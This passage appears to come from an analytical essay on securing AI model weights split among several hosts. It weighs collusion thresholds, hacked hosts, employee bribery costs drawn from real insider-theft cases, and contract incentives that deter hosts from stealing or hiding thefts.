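| Rational | Breaks the protocol if and only if it gains by doing so | It is open to the best offer |

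Classical cryptography sorts parties into honest and corrupt, and limits the number of corrupt ones. Aiyer and colleagues object that no such limit is realistic when everyone could gain by breaking the rules. For example, a 2-of-3 arrangement is secure if at most one host is corrupt, but a $20 billion prize could tempt all three. A model with only rational parties can fail if even one host is hacked, because a hacked machine may not respond to incentives. The hacker doesn't pay the host's $50 billion sanction, so raising it wouldn't deter the hacker.

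However, the original BAR model doesn't cover collusion for profit. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational parties act separately, and count any that collude as Byzantine. In a group of n parties, they allow at most (n − 2)/3 to be Byzantine, or one in a group of five and none in a group of three. Two hosts that pooled their shares for profit would exceed this limit in any group smaller than eight.

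### Coalitions that get help from a hacked host

Abraham and colleagues allow for rational parties that collude and for others with unexpected aims, which needn't be hostile. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, for example, 1% of hosts provided nearly half of all responses, although sharing files brought them no obvious benefit.

An equilibrium is *(k, b)-robust* if no member of a coalition of up to k rational parties can gain by deviating, even when b other, unpredictable parties do whatever they like, including helping the coalition. Abraham and colleagues write t instead of b, but here t is the threshold. A related property, *immunity*, means that the b parties can't reduce anyone else's payoff. Some reporting contracts lack immunity under 2-of-3, because a hacked host can cause an innocent one to pay a penalty.

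If colluders split the prize equally, honest hosting under 3-of-3 is (3, 0)-robust in the example, because even if all three hosts colluded, they would lose money. It is also (1, 1)-robust, because one rational host and one hacked host lack one share. But it isn't (2, 1)-robust, because two rational hosts with a hacked host's share can rebuild the weights and profit. Under 2-of-3, honest hosting isn't even (1, 1)-robust.

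Abraham and colleagues' protocols for rebuilding a secret require k + b to be smaller than the threshold t, because the b parties might give their shares to the coalition. This condition also helps an owner, because k + b hosts with fewer than t shares can't read the weights, whatever their motives. For joint computations, the least demanding condition in their work is 2b + k < n. Three hosts therefore can't tolerate both one hacked host and one selfish host, but four can.

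*Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation* (Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos, 2006) goes further and assumes that no party is honest and that each is either rational or controlled by a single adversary. The parties jointly compute a result and hide it among fake ones, much as in Gordon and Katz's protocol. The protocol tolerates n/2 − 2 adversarial parties, with n/2 rounded up, which is one party out of five and none out of three.

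The limit is so low because an adversary one share short of the threshold can give all its shares to a rational party. That party can then work out the result alone and has no reason to continue. The protocol prevents this so that either all the rational parties learn the result or none do. This is a goal of reconstruction, not secrecy. The protocol also keeps each party's input private from the adversary, which is closer to what an owner wants. But its rational parties want only the result of the computation, while rational hosts would want the weights themselves.

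### How one hacked host changes the example

An adversary could make the same offer to an owner's hosts. If it controls b of them and gives away their shares, a theft requires only t − b rational hosts. If the adversary takes no part of the prize, each of them gains W/(t − b), and collusion pays when

W/(t − b) > pF

The sanctions can therefore deter collusion for prizes of up to (t − b)pF, rather than up to tpF as in the single-decision condition. The table applies this limit to the $20 billion prize, with an expected loss of $7.5 billion for each willing host.

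| Arrangement | Hacked hosts | Willing hosts required | Gain for each | Largest prize the sanctions deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0 | 2 | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | $20 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 3-of-3 | 0 | 3 | $6.67 billion | $22.5 billion |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 2 | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 1 | $20 billion | $7.5 billion |

When one host is hacked, 3-of-3 is no safer than 2-of-3 is when no host is hacked. Each of the two remaining hosts would gain $10 billion from colluding against an expected loss of $7.5 billion, so 3-of-3 no longer deters collusion. Under 2-of-3 with one hacked host, a rational host can steal the model without a willing partner. It doesn't have to share the gains, solve the fair-exchange problem or compete with another thief's copy.

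The assumption that the adversary takes nothing is standard in recent work on blockchains, though it may seem generous. *STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026) studies participants who spend the same digital coins twice, and lets the Byzantine ones pass everything they steal to rational ones as bribes. *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) also divides the loot only among the rational members of a coalition. Some adversaries might not care about their share of the money, such as a government that wanted to damage a foreign AI developer.

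In Naderi and Gramoli's formulas, bribery multiplies the deposit needed to deter an attack by (b + k)/k, where b is the number of Byzantine attackers and k is the number of rational ones. The deposit doubles if half of the attackers are Byzantine. For weights, the corresponding factor is t/(t − b). With one hacked host under 3-of-3, this factor is 1.5, so the smallest sanction that protects a $20 billion prize rises from $44.4 billion to $66.7 billion.

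A hacked host also saves an outside buyer the $7.5 billion that it would have to pay a willing one.

### Whether the hacked host adds to the risk

These figures keep the chance of detection at 15%, although Shamis and colleagues assume it grows with each member of the group. If the hacked host adds as much risk as a willing third host would, the expected loss is again $10.8 billion, slightly more than each host's $10 billion gain, so 3-of-3 still deters the theft.

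But the hacked company's staff don't know about the plan, so they can't give it away by accident. The risk could even be lower than 15%, because Shamis and colleagues apply that figure to a group of three, and their formula gives a group of two only a 10.3% chance of detection. Each host's expected loss would then be $5.1 billion. A single thief under 2-of-3 would run even less risk, since it has no partner who could report it.

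However, an adversary is a dangerous partner. It might keep a copy of the weights and publish them, which would destroy most of the prize, or expose the theft to embarrass the companies involved. In the BAR model, rational parties expect Byzantine ones to do them as much harm as possible. Hosts would have reason to refuse even if they expected less harm than that. Under 3-of-3, the theft would be unprofitable for two hosts if the adversary raised the chance of exposure by just over five percentage points.

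The possibility of hacking also gives guilty hosts an excuse. Under 3-of-3, a stolen copy rebuilt from shares would normally implicate all three hosts, but each could say that hackers took its share. The owner might then discover the theft but be unable to prove who was responsible, which lowers p for every host.

A hacked host could send its share to a host that never asked for it. Under 2-of-3, the recipient could then rebuild the weights. *MPC with Friends and Foes* (Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky) points out that classical security definitions don't count it as a breach of privacy when honest parties learn each other's secrets. This is reasonable if honest parties ignore the secrets they receive, but a rational host might use them.

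### Raising the threshold to allow for hacking

An owner can offset b hacked hosts by raising the threshold t by b. In the example, a theft must require at least three willing hosts, because 20 ÷ 7.5 is about 2.7. If one host might be hacked, t has to be 4. A hacked host could also delete its share or stop responding, so n must be at least t + b to keep the model available. A 4-of-5 arrangement meets both conditions, but the owner would have to find five suitable hosts, and each additional host gives hackers another target. Refreshing the shares regularly also helps against hackers, but only if the rational hosts delete their old shares.

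### What an honest host can do

An altruistic host protects the weights mainly by withholding its share. Under 3-of-3, one such host prevents share pooling, however large the prize and however many of the other hosts are hacked. In general, preventing pooling requires n − t + 1 altruistic hosts, which is two under 2-of-3.

*Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2009) shows that a few honest parties can be much more powerful when the aim is to rebuild a secret. In its protocol, the parties reveal their shares in turn. If any of the first t − 1 parties refuses, every later party is supposed to refuse too. An early rational party therefore reveals its share, expecting a later honest party to complete the secret for everybody.

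The protocol fails only if none of the last n − t + 1 parties is honest. With 100 parties, a threshold of 50 and a 10% chance that each party is honest, the probability of failure is 0.9^51, or about 0.5%. Keeping the secret from the group would take 51 altruistic parties, while the protocol needs only one honest party among the last 51 to succeed. An "honest" party here is also one that reveals its share when its turn comes, whereas an owner needs hosts that refuse to reveal theirs.

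Honest outsiders can protect a blockchain in a way that doesn't work for secrets. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) assumes that all the validators, the computers that approve transactions, are either rational or Byzantine. Rational validators can collude and take bribes. The paper also assumes that one honest computer, whose identity nobody knows, stores the approved records and sends them to users on request. Users who see two conflicting records accept neither, so they never end up with contradictory accounts of who owns what. This works because cheating produces conflicting records that an honest computer can pass on, whereas hosts can pool their shares without producing any such evidence.

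An altruistic host can likewise report only what it sees or what someone tells it. Under 2-of-3, A and C can collude without B's knowledge, and if hackers control C, A doesn't need to approach anyone who might refuse. Under 3-of-3 with C hacked, A still needs B, and the risk that B will report the approach can deter A as before.

Altruistic hosts may therefore deter collusion best when nobody knows which hosts they are, because colluders who know can avoid them. Naderi and Gramoli assume that Byzantine participants know everyone's type. This is cautious but not absurd, since hackers who can read a company's internal messages may learn whether its managers would consider an offer to collude.

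### How likely each type is

*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) models bribery on the Ethereum blockchain. The briber holds a fraction α of the voting power, rational voters hold a fraction β of the remainder, and altruistic voters hold the rest. An owner could use similar fractions as the probabilities that each host is hacked, seeks profit or is honest.

Suppose each host has a 5% chance of being hacked, a 25% chance of being altruistic and a 70% chance of being rational, independently of the others. Suppose also that hackers who control different hosts work together, and that p stays at 15% and F at $50 billion. The table shows the probability that enough hosts are hacked or would profit from stealing.

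| Prize | 2-of-3 | 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.3 billion (middle estimate) | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| $10 billion | 13% | 0.5% |
| $20 billion (the example) | 84% | 7.9% |
| $31 billion (high estimate) | 84% | 42% |

Under 3-of-3, three rational hosts would not steal the weights for the $20 billion prize. A theft therefore requires at least one hacked host and no altruistic ones. The probability of this is 0.75³ − 0.70³ = 7.9%. If better security cut each host's chance of being hacked from 5% to 1%, and raised its chance of being rational by the same amount, the probability of theft would fall to 1.7%. Under 2-of-3, the same improvement would not change the probability of theft, because two rational hosts are already willing to steal.

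These percentages are not forecasts of theft, since willing hosts might fail to find each other or to agree. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Ong and colleagues make it for simplicity and leave other distributions to later work. An owner's hosts would probably all run the same inference software, so one flaw could expose every share. If such a flaw had a 5% chance of existing and hackers always exploited it, the risk would be at least 5% in every cell of the table.

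An owner could estimate the chance of hacking from security audits and past breaches, but it has no similar evidence of altruism, because rational and altruistic hosts behave identically until someone makes a profitable offer. Aiyer and colleagues design their protocols to work without altruistic parties, and an owner would be wise to do the same. If the altruistic 25% in the example were rational instead, the risk for a $20 billion prize would rise to 14% under 3-of-3 and 100% under 2-of-3.

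The owner can instead choose how many hacked hosts the arrangement must withstand, without estimating probabilities. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh take this approach because nobody knows how many hosts of each type there are when a system starts running. In the example, a 4-of-5 arrangement deters the theft whichever single host is hacked, even if the other four are all rational. The owner would still have to decide whether withstanding one hacked host is enough, especially since a bribed engineer can hand over the share of a company that would never sell it.

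## Why an employee may collude when the firm would not

A company that would never sell its share still depends on employees who can copy it. The sanctions in the example fall on the company, while a bribe goes to whoever hands over the share. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the host) relies on an agent (here an employee) who has different interests and whom it can't fully observe.

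### What a bribe has to cover

Suppose an employee has a chance c of getting caught and would then lose L, which includes the job, savings and perhaps several years of liberty. Taking a bribe B pays if

B > cL

Suppose that L is $20 million. For a senior engineer, this might consist of $6.5 million in lost pay (ten years at $1 million a year, with a discount factor of 0.9), $3.5 million in lost savings and the $10 million the engineer would pay to avoid prison. Suppose also that c is 30%. This is twice the example's p, because a host's access logs could expose the employee even if the stolen model never turned up. Any bribe above $6 million is then enough. If an employee who got caught also had to give up the bribe, the bribe would have to exceed $8.6 million.

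Under 2-of-3 sharing, a buyer needs one employee at each of two hosts. The two bribes cost $12 million, or 0.06% of the $20 billion prize, whereas buying the same shares from the companies would cost more than $15 billion. Requiring a third share was enough to deter the companies at this prize, but it adds only $6 million to the cost of bribing employees. Even the low estimate of W, $0.3 billion, is 25 times the cost of two bribes.

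The buyer could be another host. Suppose A wants the model and B's management refuses to collude. A already has one share, so under 2-of-3 it can bribe one of B's engineers and keep the whole prize. After its expected sanction of $7.5 billion, A nets about $12.5 billion, five times what it would net by colluding with B's management. Under 3-of-3, A must also bribe an employee of the third host, but it nets almost the same amount. Based on the companies' losses, 3-of-3 is safe at this prize only if nobody can get a share without the company's consent.

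A's shareholders might not have agreed to the theft either. If the head of A's AI laboratory expected a $30 million bonus for catching up with the owner and a personal loss of $6 million, stealing the model would pay for that manager even if it was a bad gamble for the company.

Secret sharing protects the weights against a single bribed employee, because one share reveals nothing about them. A share is also awkward to sell, because it looks like random numbers and a buyer can't tell whether it is real without a matching piece from another host. The buyer would probably want to test samples from both employees before paying in full, and the employees would have to trust the buyer to pay.

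### What insiders have accepted

Real bribes have often been much smaller than $6 million. In a theft disclosed in 2025, criminals bribed support agents in India to obtain data on more than 69,000 customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that staff at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employed some of the agents, received $200 for each photograph of customer data. The newsletter writer Molly White reports that the agents earned less than $5,000 a year, which would make $200 at least two weeks' pay.

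The complaint alleges that the bribes totaled $500,000 or more, according to MEXC, another crypto exchange. That may have been about 0.2% of the $307 million in expenses that Coinbase reported from the theft (Fortune, 2025). The complaint also alleges that team leaders and managers took part. TaskUs denies this and says it found only two employees who stole data. Coinbase's chief executive announced in December that a former agent had been arrested in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

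Security companies have had the same problem. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach* reports that CrowdStrike fired an employee who had sold pictures of his screen to a criminal group. OODA Loop's article of the same title reports that the group said it paid $25,000. CrowdStrike said its systems remained secure.

The closest parallel to a stolen share is the case of Peter Williams, who became general manager of Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Williams stole at least eight trade secrets from the company over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, the contracts promised him more than $4 million, and he received at least $1.3 million. Prosecutors put the loss at $35 million. In 2026 a judge sentenced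 him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency and property including a house, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

If Williams weighed the risks at all, he must have put his expected loss below the roughly $4 million he hoped to earn. He kept selling after he knew the FBI was investigating, which suggests he thought he was unlikely to be caught.

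Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, carried out the best-known theft of AI secrets. He copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The case did not involve a simple bribe, but around that time a Chinese start-up offered him an executive job at about $14,800 a month, Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports, and he later founded his own company in China. His lawyers argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

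A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one year less a day and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. The US has since imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

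Other sentences have been heavier, such as that of Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology. He received 46 months in prison and had to pay about $177,000 in fines and restitution, according to the US Department of Justice. But an engineer who expected a sentence like Ding's might put L well below $20 million. If L were $5 million, the necessary bribe would be only $1.5 million.

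We can't tell from these cases how many employees refuse bribes, or how many sell secrets and never get caught. The cases also mostly involve information that someone can photograph or store in a few files, whereas a share of a frontier model takes up terabytes.

### Pay that makes the job worth keeping

A host could also pay its engineers more, which is Becker and Stigler's remedy for police corruption. At a discount factor of 0.9, an extra $1 million a year adds $10 million to what an engineer has to lose (L) and $3 million to the necessary bribe. Giving this raise to 50 people at each of three hosts would cost $150 million a year and increase the price of two bribes from $12 million to $18 million. For two bribes to cost as much as the $20 billion prize, each employee would need to have $33 billion to lose.

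Higher pay deters bribery better when each employee can sell only a little. A raise of $5,000 a year would raise the bribe a support agent needed by $15,000, the alleged price of 75 photographs. That would not have been enough to deter one TaskUs employee, who the complaint alleges sometimes took 200 photographs in a day.

Deferred pay is cheaper for the host because it can replace part of the ordinary salary. If an engineer has $10 million in company shares that vest over several years and are forfeited after a theft, the bribe must again rise by $3 million. Deferral also helps with employees who are about to leave and have no job to protect. Ding, for example, downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. A host could hold back part of an engineer's pay until the model is out of date, even if the engineer leaves sooner.

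### How many people a buyer must bribe

A host can also require several people to approve any copying of its share. If a theft takes t hosts and k employees at each, the bribes cost at least

t × k × cL

This total grows slowly compared with the prize. But each extra person may raise the chance that everyone gets caught, and may report the buyer instead of accepting. The table assumes that two employees have a 30% chance of getting caught, that each additional employee adds the same independent risk, and that each person the buyer approaches has a 20% chance of reporting the buyer.

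| Hosts needed | Employees at each | Bribes if c stays at 30% | Bribes if c grows with the group | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $12 million | $12 million | 64% |
| 2 | 2 | $24 million | $41 million | 41% |
| 3 | 2 | $36 million | $79 million | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | $54 million | $144 million | 13% |

Even in the last row, the bribes cost less than 1% of the prize. The buyer's main problem is finding nine people who will all keep quiet, so requiring more approvals helps mainly by making it more likely that someone will report the scheme.

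That benefit depends on the employees deciding independently. Colleagues who have worked together for years can judge whom to ask, and one who has accepted a bribe can recruit the others. The complaint against TaskUs describes two employees who did this. If a manager can order two subordinates to approve a transfer, the buyer may need to bribe only the manager. A second approver who signs whatever a trusted colleague sends adds no protection.

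A host can make such collusion harder by choosing the second approver at random from another department, or by giving that role to someone who works for the owner. Employees at different hosts are less likely to know each other, but the buyer can deal with each of them separately.

The rule must also cover every way of copying the share. If two engineers have to approve a download but one technician can copy a backup, k is 1. An owner should ask each host how few employees could copy the share together, counting those who maintain the machines and the access logs.

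### Access, rotation and limits on copying

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, recommended that developers protect their weights by keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and setting up programmes against insider threats. It found that frontier developers had not yet fully adopted its urgent recommendations, most of which they could carry out within about a year if they made them a priority.

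A year later, progress was still limited. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing the second of RAND's five security levels and moving towards the third, which covers insider threats. The estimate did not cover hosts. Thiergart also argued that government security clearances take too long for AI companies, and that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would slow research too much. The second objection applies less to hosts, whose staff can run a share without studying the model.

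Giving fewer employees access makes it harder for a buyer to find one willing to sell. Suppose each person who can copy a share has a 1% chance of being willing to sell it. If 10 people at each of two hosts have access, there is a 0.9% chance that both hosts have at least one willing seller. With 30 people at each, the chance is 6.8%.

Rotating staff can therefore increase the risk of collusion. Banks move employees between jobs so that a successor can uncover a continuing fraud, but an employee needs to leak a share only once. If each host replaced all ten people with access every year, 30 people at each host would have had access after three years, and a buyer could combine a share from the first year with one from the third. Refreshing the shares at every change of staff prevents this. The buyer then needs willing sellers at both hosts in the same year, which has a 2.7% chance of happening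 over three years. That is still higher than if the same ten people stayed throughout, so rotation makes sense only if it uncovers enough wrongdoing to outweigh the added risk.

RAND also suggested physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At eight bytes per weight, one full set of pieces for a model with two trillion weights is 16 terabytes. Sending it over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take almost five months, and by then the copy would have lost most of its commercial value.

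But the hosts can't put such a limit on the link between them, because they need that link to run the model. At 20 gigabits per second, an employee could disguise the same data as normal traffic and send it to an accomplice at the other host in less than two hours.

An employee could also carry the data out, since 16 terabytes fits on one large hard drive. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams copied it to a portable drive. Hosts can guard against this by disabling ports, encrypting disks and searching people at the door, as long as the rules also apply to managers.

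### Rewards for employees who report a bribe

The owner could also outbid the buyer. Suppose it pays a reward R to any employee who reports an attempted bribe. The employee now compares R with B − cL, so the buyer has to offer more than R + cL. When criminals demanded a ransom from Coinbase, it refused and instead offered $20 million for information leading to arrests and convictions. A reward of that size would raise the price of each bribe from $6 million to $26 million, and the owner would pay the reward only if somebody reported an offer.

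A buyer who values the weights at $20 billion could afford $26 million, but would still risk approaching someone who reports the offer. If the buyer is host A, a report could expose it to the full $50 billion sanction. Under 2-of-3, a 20% chance that B's engineer would report is enough to deter A. Under 3-of-3, A has to bribe an engineer at each of the other hosts, and an 11% chance that each would report is enough. These thresholds are higher than the 5% that deterred A from approaching B's management, because A keeps the whole prize when it bribes engineers.

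A could reduce the risk by using an intermediary who didn't reveal A's name. Williams signed his contracts under a false name, and a buyer can do the same. A foreign government would have less to fear from being reported anyway.

Fake offers can make employees suspicious of real ones. The owner and host could hire testers to offer bribes, then dismiss any employee who accepted. If half of all offers were tests, and failing one cost an engineer $6.5 million in lost pay, a real bribe would have to exceed $12.5 million. Frequent tests might damage trust within the company, and dishonest employees might invent offers to collect the reward for reporting them. Before paying a reward, the owner could ask for messages or payments that investigators could trace.

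Employees need to be able to report directly to the owner. When Trenchant learned that its tools had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry. He suspended another employee, and the company later fired that person, who denies any theft.

### Why a host may hide a theft it discovers

A host will spend more on these controls if it has to pay when they fail, but the law doesn't always require it to. US criminal law generally holds a company responsible for an employee's crime only if the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. An engineer who sells a share to an outsider doesn't clearly meet either condition, so the owner should make the host liable for such a sale in the hosting contract.

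Even a liable host may spend too little on preventing theft, because it expects most thefts to stay secret. Suppose better controls would reduce the annual chance of a theft by one percentage point, and a discovered theft would cost the host $18 billion, the round figure for an ordinary breach. If the chance of discovery is 15%, the controls would save the host an average of $27 million a year. An owner that would lose $20 billion from a theft, whether or not it was discovered, would be willing to spend up to $200 million a year on the same controls.

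A heavier penalty would encourage the host to spend more, but also to hide any theft it found. If the host reports the theft, it loses $18 billion for certain. If it says nothing, the chance of exposure is 15%, so even if the cover-up raised its loss to $50 billion, its expected loss would be $7.5 billion. With those losses, hiding the theft costs the host less on average unless the chance of exposure is above 36%.

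Uber hid a breach in 2016 by paying two hackers $100,000 to delete data on 57 million people and keep quiet. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later, and Uber paid US states $148 million. A jury convicted its former security chief in 2022 for his part in the cover-up. The lawsuit over the Coinbase theft similarly accuses TaskUs of hiding a breach. It alleges that the company fired 226 employees in January 2025 and, a month later, the human resources team investigating the breach. TaskUs rejects the allegations and says it reported the theft to Coinbase immediately, according to Weiss.

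A host may also prefer not to look for theft by its employees. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that strict liability can discourage a company from monitoring its staff, because discovering their crimes makes the company more likely to be punished. The owner can counter this by arranging to receive the access logs directly, so that it can discover a theft too.

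The contract can also charge less for a theft that the host reports promptly. In the example, a host that can report confidentially is better off reporting a theft if doing so costs it less than $7.5 billion. A charge of $5 billion would meet this condition and would make the better controls worth up to $50 million a year to a host that expected to discover every theft, compared with $27 million before.

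The charge for a single share can be much lower, because the theft does little harm if the owner hears about it in time. The stolen share is useless until the buyer gets another from the same period, and the hosts can refresh their shares before that happens. A host that hides the theft gives the buyer time to find a second employee.
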